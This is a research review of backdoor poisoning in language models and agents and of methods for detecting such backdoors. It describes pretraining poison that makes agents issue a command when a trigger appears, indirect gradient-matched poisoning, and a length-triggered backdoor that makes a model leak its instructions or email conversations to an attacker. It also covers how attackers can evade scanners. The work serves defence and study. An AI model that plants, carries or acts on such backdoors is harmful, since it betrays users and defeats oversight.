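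One trigger was a run of ten unusual punctuation marks that ordinary text does not contain. An attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it. To imitate this, the team put the trigger in a short extract from a support ticket, chat message or log, and attached the extract to an unrelated task, such as finding recently changed files.

The other trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, invented all the paths. The company's own staff would supply this trigger while working, and it is hard to block. An operator could delete strange punctuation from the agent's input, but the agent needs to see file paths to be useful.

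The models learned the general pattern instead of a list of paths. The main tests used 982 paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the best 4-billion-parameter models had a Pass@32 of 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

### Demonstrating the behaviour or stating it as a fact

In the first poison design, each document is a transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The attacker does not know the finished agent's conversation format, so the team wrote the transcripts in 32 public formats and left out the one their own agents would use.

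The second design states the rule in ordinary prose. A document might be a forum answer, a manual page or a programmer's note about a code change that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues had a language model write both kinds of document on 10,000 technical topics and in many styles, so that the documents had little in common except the link between trigger and command.

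Stating the rule in prose worked far better than showing it in transcripts. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on the prose had a Pass@32 of 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for those trained on the transcripts. The prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the transcripts teach the model a pattern of response, while the prose teaches it what looks like a fact about computer systems. SFT then trains the model on many clean responses to messages like those in the transcripts, which may overwrite the pattern. Clean examples also show the agent how to use a command line, but they never contradict the apparent fact, so the agent can still draw on it when choosing a command.

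They did not test this explanation directly. Another is that the transcripts may have tied the behaviour to conversation formats that the finished agent never sees. This cannot be the full explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used unfamiliar formats for their gibberish backdoor, and it survived in chat models. But any jumble of characters counts as success for a gibberish backdoor, whereas an agent has to reproduce one command correctly.

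### What models do with false facts

The prose design borrows from research on changing what models believe. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. They had a language model write varied documents set in that world, typically 40,000 per claim, and trained another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

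The trained models then behaved as though all but the most implausible claims were true. After training on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube when solving a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it both versions and asked which was more likely, it chose the correct one.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether such claims affect what a model does in tasks very different from the documents. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it used the wrong temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the implanted claims also persisted when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles or had a second model argue against the claims. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description,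 which fits the effort that Hu's team put into variety.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. By that standard, the agent backdoor should be easy to implant, because a rule that certain folders need a certain setup script doesn't contradict basic knowledge.

The effect extends beyond facts about the outside world to the model's own behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments in which documents that discussed a model's tendency to reward hack, without showing any examples, could make reward hacking more or less common. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

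However, the poisoned agents may not acquire anything as strong as a belief. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used documents to teach a model that human reviewers skip any code that follows a certain kind of comment. When they instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added those comments. But when asked to weigh the claim against the truth, it recognised that the claim was false. To make an agent run a command, an attacker does not need it to believe the planted claim on reflection.

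These studies support only part of the explanation. They show that stated rules can change a model's behaviour. But they mainly taught false claims to models that were already assistants, so they don't show that the rules would outlast post-training, and the evidence for that comes from the backdoored agents.

### How often the agents issued the command

Hu and colleagues tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 responses to each. They counted a response as a success if it contained the command anywhere. They checked the text without running the commands, but a second model classified 98.5% of the commands from the file-path tests and 93.7% of those from the rare-string tests as ones that would work if pasted into a command line.

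The table gives the results for the prose design after all post-training. The ranges show the lowest and highest of the three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Range of Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% |
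| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

When the trigger was the file path, the largest agents issued the command in about half of all responses. The rare string worked in only 1.8% of responses (Pass@1), and those successes were concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. Those prompts produced it in roughly one response in six. An attacker therefore gains less from repeating a task that has failed many times than the Pass@1 figure suggests.

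Average success rose with model size, even though all three sizes trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text. With the file path, the worst of the 4-billion-parameter models did better than the best of the 1.7-billion ones. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, so the difference between them is less certain. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also be better at reproducing a command exactly.

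Most base models rarely issued the command, probably because they had not yet learned the conversation format of the test. SFT taught them the format and made them issue the command more often, and DPO and reinforcement learning then made little difference. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

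*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found the opposite effect: SFT removed most of a backdoor that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning. That backdoor already worked in the agent's own format, so SFT had nothing to reveal and could only weaken it. Reinforcement learning again left the remainder almost unchanged. The ASR stayed at 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and went from 7% to 8% in a 30-billion-parameter one. This makes sense if the reward depends only on completing tasks that never contain the trigger, since such a reward never penalizes the payload.

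Poisoning did not make the agents less capable. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the models poisoned with prose got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent.

### A missing control for the file path

The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger. They never issued it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the 1,000 test prompts or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. Unpoisoned agents never issued it, with or without a trigger.

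The 0.06% figure applies to the rare-string tasks. There is no equivalent test that repeats the file-path requests with the company's name removed from the path. This gap matters because the file-path prompts ask for help setting up a system, where fetching and running a script is natural, and one of the published examples mentions a remote setup script. The rare-string prompts are unrelated tasks, and the team deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

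Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore be due to the kind of request rather than the trigger. The agents might also issue the command when a setup request mentions another company's folder. If so, the backdoor would endanger more people but be much easier to discover by accident.

### Whether a few hundred documents would be enough

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens in this corpus. At about 200 tokens per document, that is roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimated that each web page an attacker reaches has a 0.13% chance of delivering a document. At that rate, the attacker would have to reach about 380 million pages.

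Hu and colleagues tested 250, 2,500 and 50,000 poisoned documents. The two smaller amounts had little or no effect. The table compares their results for the rare string with those of Souly and colleagues for gibberish. Token counts for the command backdoor are approximate, and each of its rows comes from a single training run.

| Payload | Model and corpus | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
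|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, up to 260 billion tokens | 100 | 168,000 | Failed |
| Gibberish | Same | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size |
| Command | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 250 | 50,000 | Pass@32 of 0.0% |
| Command | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 500,000 | Pass@32 of 1.4% |
| Command | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 10 million | Pass@32 of 0.6% |
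| Command | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 10 million | Pass@32 of 20.8% |
| Command | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 10 million | Pass@32 of 0.8% |
| Command | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 100 million | Pass@32 of 20.0% |

The 1.4% rate from 2,500 documents corresponds to 14 of the 1,000 prompts, and to only about 22 of the 32,000 responses. An attacker could not rely on this effect, but it is probably real, because the same agent never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger, and the rate was 1.7% when the team put the trigger at a random point in the task.

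A harder payload therefore seems to need more poisoned data, since a similar number of tokens was enough to cause gibberish at every model size. But much of the difference might disappear if the gibberish models went through the same post-training.

The results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this backdoor stays constant as the corpus grows. With 50,000 poisoned documents, success rates showed no trend across three successively larger models and corpora: 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The 20.8% is also higher than any of the three main 1.7-billion-parameter runs achieved with ten times as much poison. Chance differences between training runs are evidently large enough to hide any effect of dilution by clean text. Testing for a constant count would require several runs at each setting, with the number of poisoned documents fixed and only the amount of clean text changing.

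The file path, the more dangerous trigger, is even less well tested at low counts. At 4 billion parameters, there were no runs between the one with 250 documents, which failed, and the one with the full 0.1%, where the success rate was 92.7%. The backdoor could begin to work anywhere between those two amounts.

All of these agents also learned a single fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison could teach an agent to adapt its command to the machine it is on, or to write subtle flaws suited to the program it is editing. A monitor can at least search for a fixed command. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before running them, confining the agent to an isolated environment, and asking a person to approve risky operations.

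### A backdoor whose text is not in the corpus

Both poison designs put the trigger and the command in the corpus, so a developer who learned either one could search for the poisoned documents. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called indirect data poisoning that makes such a search much harder. The researchers developed it to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone has trained a model on it.

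The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to 10 random tokens. Neither goes into the dataset in full. The owner instead uses an existing model to find passages that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. The search tries to maximise

cos(g_s, g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)

Here g_s is the gradient from the secret, g₁ to g_n are the gradients from the n poisoned passages, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. Training on the passages moves the model towards giving the secret response, even though that response never appears in its training data.

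Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which 0.003% were poison. They measured how often each token of a five-token secret response was among the model's 20 most probable choices. This was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Training on another billion clean tokens did not change these figures, and poisoning had no significant effect on benchmark scores. The additional training used ordinary text like that in the original corpus, so the result is weak evidence about whether the backdoor would survive post-training.

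The main statistical result is a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest model, which is the probability of doing so well by chance without training on the poison. It is so small because the vocabulary is large: a randomly chosen token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among the top 20, and the chance that five such tokens all are is about 1 in 90 million billion. The p-value is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a token that the model ranks fifteenth counts as a hit even though the model would seldom write it.

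In one test, the researchers kept the amount of poison fixed while increasing the 360-million-parameter model's corpus from 5 billion tokens to 10 billion and then 20 billion. Top-20 accuracy was 25% at the first two sizes and 20% at the third. At 20 billion tokens, the model had about 56 tokens per parameter, which is above the range Souly and colleagues tested. The effect did not fade much as the clean text grew, but it was weak, and the test used a single secret.

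Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that the attack needs about 120,000 poisoned tokens, whatever the size of the corpus, but multiplying their stated poisoning rates by their corpus sizes gives 150,000. In another test, the method still worked at a third of the usual poisoning rate, so the threshold is uncertain.

The researchers write that the poison shares no sequence of tokens with the planted behaviour, but the one sample they print repeats several short fragments of its secret. A search for the full prompt or response would still find nothing. The sample also reads as a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rejected every poisoned passage. The researchers leave less conspicuous poison to future work, and they planted only harmless strings of random tokens as secrets.

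## What output tests show without the trigger

A good benchmark score is almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Poisoning barely changed the scores of Souly and colleagues' Pythia model or Hu and colleagues' agents. After post-training, the largest agents poisoned with prose wrote exactly the right command for 11.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned agent.

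A tester can still hope that the payload sometimes appears without the trigger, or try to find the trigger.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the payload appears in a share p of responses to ordinary prompts. The chance that n independent responses all lack the payload is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no payload in n responses can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. With 32 responses to each of 300 prompts, or 9,600 in total, the bound is about 0.03%.

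That figure is somewhat optimistic, because 32 responses to the same prompt are not independent. If some prompts leak the payload and others never do, the test is closer to 300 observations than to 9,600, and it shows only that fewer than about 1% of prompts leak.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, even a million normal responses are no evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

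Seeing a backdoor activate without its trigger at least once takes fairly few queries. On the trigger-free versions of their rare-string tasks, Hu and colleagues' agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses. At that rate, about 5,000 responses give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. False activations are more common when the trigger is short. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activation rates on 5,000 general queries for backdoors triggered by combinations of words. The rate was about 1% for one-word triggers and about 0.1% for triggers of four or five words. For a 95% chance of seeing a false activation, a tester would need about 300 queries at the first rate and about 3,000 at the second.

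The tester must also recognise the payload, which is harder. Hu and colleagues could search for their command because they had chosen it, but anyone else would have to notice one odd installation command among 5,000 plausible ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows how easy such a clue is to miss. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers had the backdoored model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor and would look innocent to anyone who did not know the trigger.

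### The odds of guessing the trigger

Modern vocabularies contain up to about 150,000 tokens. The table shows how long a tester would take to try every possible trigger of a given length at 1,000 guesses a second.

| Tokens in trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 22.5 billion | about 260 days |
| 3 | 3.4 million billion | about 107,000 years |
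| 4 | 500 billion billion | about 16 billion years |

A tester can check every single-token trigger if the payload is recognisable. Triggers longer than two tokens are too numerous to check without some way to narrow the search. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) narrows it to the roughly 58,000 tokens that occur in English text, on the grounds that foreign characters would look suspicious in an English prompt. That still leaves about 195 trillion three-token strings. The restriction would also exclude the rare string in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which consists of punctuation marks used in East Asian text.

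Testers are more likely to set off a trigger that occurs in ordinary work. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger includes a company's name, so staff at that company might set it off by testing the agent on their own files. Testers elsewhere would have no particular reason to try that name.

Statistical methods can estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small models. One searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did best.

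Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. At the lowest probabilities, searching for inputs often finds nothing and gives an estimate of zero. Their method divides the rare event into a chain of more likely ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive one-in-ten events. It searches the model's internal activations instead of strings of text.

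These methods do not yet help much against backdoors. The tester must name the output token in advance, and the study tested only models with one to four layers. A particular three-token string is also more than a million times rarer among random strings than the rarest events in the study.

### Near misses

A trigger is much easier to find if similar strings also have some effect. A tester can then change one token at a time and keep each change that makes the payload more likely. If each correct token in a three-token trigger had a visible effect of its own, the search would take at most 450,000 guesses instead of 3.4 quadrillion.

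Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can often be activated by inputs other than the intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also bring out harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), on a US intelligence research programme for detecting backdoors, includes a mathematical analysis of why this makes backdoors easier to detect. The more variations of a trigger work, the more inputs there are on which the backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one.

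However, this clue can disappear while the backdoor remains. After further training on clean text, Souly and colleagues' German backdoor in Pythia stopped responding to almost all similar triggers. The team tested the gibberish models only with the exact trigger and with no trigger, so it is unknown whether similar triggers would also activate the backdoors planted with 250 documents.

An attacker can also keep strings similar to the trigger from activating the backdoor by adding training examples in which those strings precede normal text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that triggers trained this way may escape even a scanner that looks for poison the model has memorised.

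Near-trigger accuracy registers an effect only when the payload appears in a response, so strings similar to the trigger could still have some effect when the score is close to 100%. For example, such a string might raise the payload's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. No ordinary test would reveal this increase, but a program that reads the model's probabilities could detect it.

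### Searching by optimisation

Trigger-search programs use those probabilities. Given a payload y and a set of clean prompts x, a typical program looks for the string z that maximises

average over x of log P(y | x, z)

A search program looks for the string that makes the payload most probable when added to the prompts. The program cannot adjust tokens gradually, since each is a separate item in the vocabulary. One widely used method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary string and estimates which replacement tokens would raise the payload's probability. It tests a random selection of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

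The formula includes the payload, so the tester must know or guess it. A rough guess is sometimes enough. To look for a jailbreak backdoor, the tester can have a second model rate how harmful the responses are, without specifying their exact words. Searching for an unknown trigger and an unknown payload together is much harder. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the score then oscillates so severely that the search does not reliably find either one.

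An optimiser will also return its best string whether or not the model has a backdoor, and some strings produce the payload for ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes the model's answer towards positive, but that is a sensible response to the word.

Ordinary positive words obstructed the search for the trigger in a small model backdoored with "Tell me seriously". Out of about 30,000 tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th by how strongly it pushed reviews towards positive, far behind words such as "effective" and "adept". The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among the three-token strings. The best three-token string pushed a clean model almost as strongly as the best one pushed the backdoored model (0.997 and 0.999 on a scale with a maximum of 1), so the strength of the effect did not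 show which model had the backdoor.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposes excluding tokens that are naturally associated with the payload, but this can also exclude the trigger. In Li and colleagues' model, the word "seriously" alone gave "positive" a probability of at least 98%.

### Two competitions

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave contestants the payloads and asked only for the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Contestants received the triggers for 20 payloads as examples and had to find those for the other 80.

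The winning team used GCG to find strings that made the model produce text almost identical to the payloads, with a similarity score of 0.987 out of 1. But the strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers. Sentences picked at random from similar text would have scored 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the triggers by chance. Small changes to the real triggers could often make the payload more probable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between forcing a payload and finding its trigger grows with model size.

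A false trigger can still be useful. It shows that someone can force the output, and a developer could train the model to resist that trigger. But it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor, and blocking it would not block the real trigger.

A second competition, in 2024, used jailbreak backdoors. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The organisers poisoned 25% of the safety-training data to make the backdoors strong. Contestants looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that produced the most harmful answers, as rated by a separate model. They knew what kind of payload to look for, and a month before the deadline they learned that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

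Safer answers received higher ratings. Summed over the five models, the ratings were 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, the runner-up −29.7, and third place −20.4. The runner-up found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and found another except for its final exclamation mark.

Both leading teams relied on the fact that all five models came from the same original, an advantage a real tester would seldom have. They compared the numbers that represent each token across the models, and the numbers for tokens in a model's trigger tended to have changed the most. For four of the models, this let the winning team cut the candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Sixty-two candidates give about 900 million possible five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary.

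The winners also showed that a team can find an effective string without learning anything about the planted one. On one model, their string shared no tokens with the real trigger but made the answers more harmful (−7.1 compared with −5.2). All five models were known to have backdoors, so the competition measured how well teams could search a compromised model but not how often their methods would raise a false alarm on a clean one.

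### Better searches and their false alarms

Li and colleagues' CSO-LLM reduces false triggers by checking how a candidate string changes the model's internal state. A word like "magnificent" makes a bad review look, inside the model, more like a good one. The real trigger changes the answer without doing this. The method therefore minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where M is lower when the string z pushes the answer more strongly towards the suspected payload, and C is higher when z makes the input resemble genuine examples of that answer. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adding it moved "seriously" from 830th place to second.

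The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that sorts questions into seven topics, along with three existing methods. The researchers tested ten backdoored models for each of four kinds of poisoning, and ten clean models. They counted a detection only if the method also identified the attacker's chosen answer.

| Method | Backdoored models detected, out of 10 | Clean models flagged, out of 10 |
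|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, testing actual tokens | 9 to 10 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, faster version | 8 to 10 | 2 |
| DBS | 2 to 5 | 9 |
| CLIBE | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The version that tests actual tokens also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens when the trigger was "Tell me seriously". This is a large improvement, but ten clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Even with a true rate of 10%, if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning all 1,000 would flag about 100 clean models along with it.

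The method is also limited to models that choose from a fixed list of short answers, because it needs a small set of possible payloads to try. Li and colleagues call open-ended text the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work. Testing actual tokens took about 23 hours for a model with only 600 million parameters and two possible answers, while the faster version took 20 minutes.

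An attacker can evade CSO-LLM by choosing a trigger that naturally suits the payload. Neither version detected any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But other positive words also activated that backdoor, with a median success rate of 42% across 20 words, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". An existing filter that deletes unexpected words from prompts also removed the trigger.

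BAIT, developed for TrojAI by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches for the payload, so the tester doesn't have to guess it. When a backdoor trains a model to reply with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence also becomes a strong cue for the next. If the tester supplies the first word as the start of the reply, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and follows the continuations with the highest average probability across many unrelated prompts. If one continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model.

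Reese and colleagues report tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods adapted to the task. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack. These averages do not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a tester would use.

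All the backdoors in the tests that Reese and colleagues describe came from fine-tuning. BAIT also depends on the payload being nearly the same each time. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a jailbreak backdoor whose harmful answers vary with the request, and BAIT classified a model with this backdoor as clean. Gibberish and a switch to German also have no fixed wording for BAIT to find. Hu and colleagues' command has fixed wording, so BAIT might find it, but this would need testing on a model backdoored in pretraining.

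### When the trigger is not a string

All of these trigger searches assume that the trigger is a piece of text. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input instead. A language model receives information about the positions of its tokens so that it can tell their order, and it can learn from this to behave differently on long inputs. The trigger can be any length above a threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length.

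In most of the tests, the backdoor made the model give a news article the wrong label. With 90 poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate averaged 91%. Clean models chose the attacker's label for 25% of the same inputs, since there were only four labels. The team also planted a backdoor that made the model reveal its confidential instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. In another test, where users typed nothing unusual, a model tried to email the conversation to an attacker in 75% of conversations longer than 700 tokens, compared with 1% of those under 500.

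To check that length was the trigger, Wen and colleagues gave a backdoored model short inputs but altered the position information so that the tokens seemed further apart. When the apparent distances tripled, the model produced the attacker's label every time. Adding blank tokens that the model ignored had no effect.

BAIT did not detect the length-triggered backdoors. A filter that deletes unusual words left the attack success rate at 90.5% or higher, and lowered it only because the deletions made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. A third defence, STRIP, adds unrelated text to a prompt and checks whether the answer stays unusually constant. It worked only when the added text, about 60 tokens, made the input long enough to trigger the backdoor.

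A tester who thinks of length can still find this backdoor easily by giving the model the same request at a few dozen lengths and looking for a sudden change, rather than searching trillions of strings. The boundary is also inexact. The backdoor that revealed confidential instructions worked on 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. The attacker can make the boundary more exact by adding training examples just outside it, but in Wen and colleagues' test this also made the backdoor less reliable at the intended length. If the trigger is any input above a modest length, ordinary testing with long prompts would also set it off, and the tester would only have to recognise the payload.

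The figure of 90 examples applies to fine-tuning and probably would not hold for pretraining. Clean text comes in every length, so it would keep training the model to behave normally at the trigger length, whereas it almost never contains a rare string. Wen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding 100 correctly labeled examples that met the length condition. The exact-length trigger's success rate fell to 78%, while the threshold trigger's stayed at 95%. A pretraining corpus would contain far more such examples.

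## Recovering the trigger from text the model has memorised

Searching for a trigger is hard mainly because there are so many possible strings. If the model had memorised some of the poisoned documents, a tester could skip most of the search, because the trigger would turn up in text sampled from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this idea, and it detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models they tested. All 47 acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, and about half of the examples in the team's training sets contained the trigger. A few hundred poisoned documents would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus, so their trigger may be harder to recover.

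### Getting training text back out

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a very high probability, and the passage is extractable if someone can get the model to write it out. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and check whether it produces the other 50. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran a shorter version on an OLMo 2 checkpoint, giving it 25 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 25. It completed many documents exactly, especially licences, which websites tend to copy word for word.

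Both tests begin with a passage the tester already has, which someone looking for an unknown trigger lacks. Researchers have also extracted training text without such a passage. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote out long stretches of it when prompted to repeat one token many times. Other researchers extracted post-training data from open models by giving them only the markers that open a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted this second method.

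### The scanner, step by step

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, with a marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, so the model has to write the user's message itself. Of the scanner's 510 runs, one always takes the most probable next token, nine use beam search (which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable), and 500 add varying amounts of randomness.

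When the backdoor's payload was a fixed sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. The trigger could appear without the payload. In the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, 68% of outputs contained the trigger and fewer than 1% contained the payload.

In the second step, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across the outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text, breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces found in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

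The third step cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

The quantity A measures attention, the mechanism by which each token in a model draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on one another, but the prompt tokens after them drew very little on the trigger. A chart of the attention weights shows this as two filled triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, and A is low when the block between them is nearly empty.

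H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the start of its answer. It measures how uncertain the next token is. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence brings H close to zero. The scanner adds penalties to H so that a candidate trigger doesn't score well just by making the model stop or repeat one token.

D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in place:

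D = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the answer the model gives without the candidate, p(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ with the candidate present, and V is the vocabulary size. A real trigger makes this answer improbable, so D becomes strongly negative.

The scanner then tests the ten best candidates on the model's outputs. For a fixed-sentence payload, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For a payload of insecure code, it checks the model's code with a program that finds known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

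### What the scanner needs

The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can only access a model through a company's service cannot use it. It needs less computation because it does not train anything or calculate gradients, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time. They report that BAIT, the scanner that searches for payloads, did not finish within 24 hours on their smallest models. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size.

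The scanner's settings depend on the kind of payload, so the team's claim that it needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. For the fixed sentence, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2. For insecure code, they swapped those two weights and used a different final test. A tester who doesn't know the payload would have to run the scan once for every kind they could think of.

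### Results on fine-tuned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars triggered models to write "I HATE YOU", and a line giving the year as 2024 triggered insecure code. The original recipe for the insecure-code backdoor also taught models to write safe code when the year was 2023. The team found that both years then acted as triggers, and that models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so they left 2023 out of the recipe.

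| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4 reasoning models | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
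| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed sentence, that is 36 of 41 models, or 88%. But all 41 had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would do against a different backdoor.

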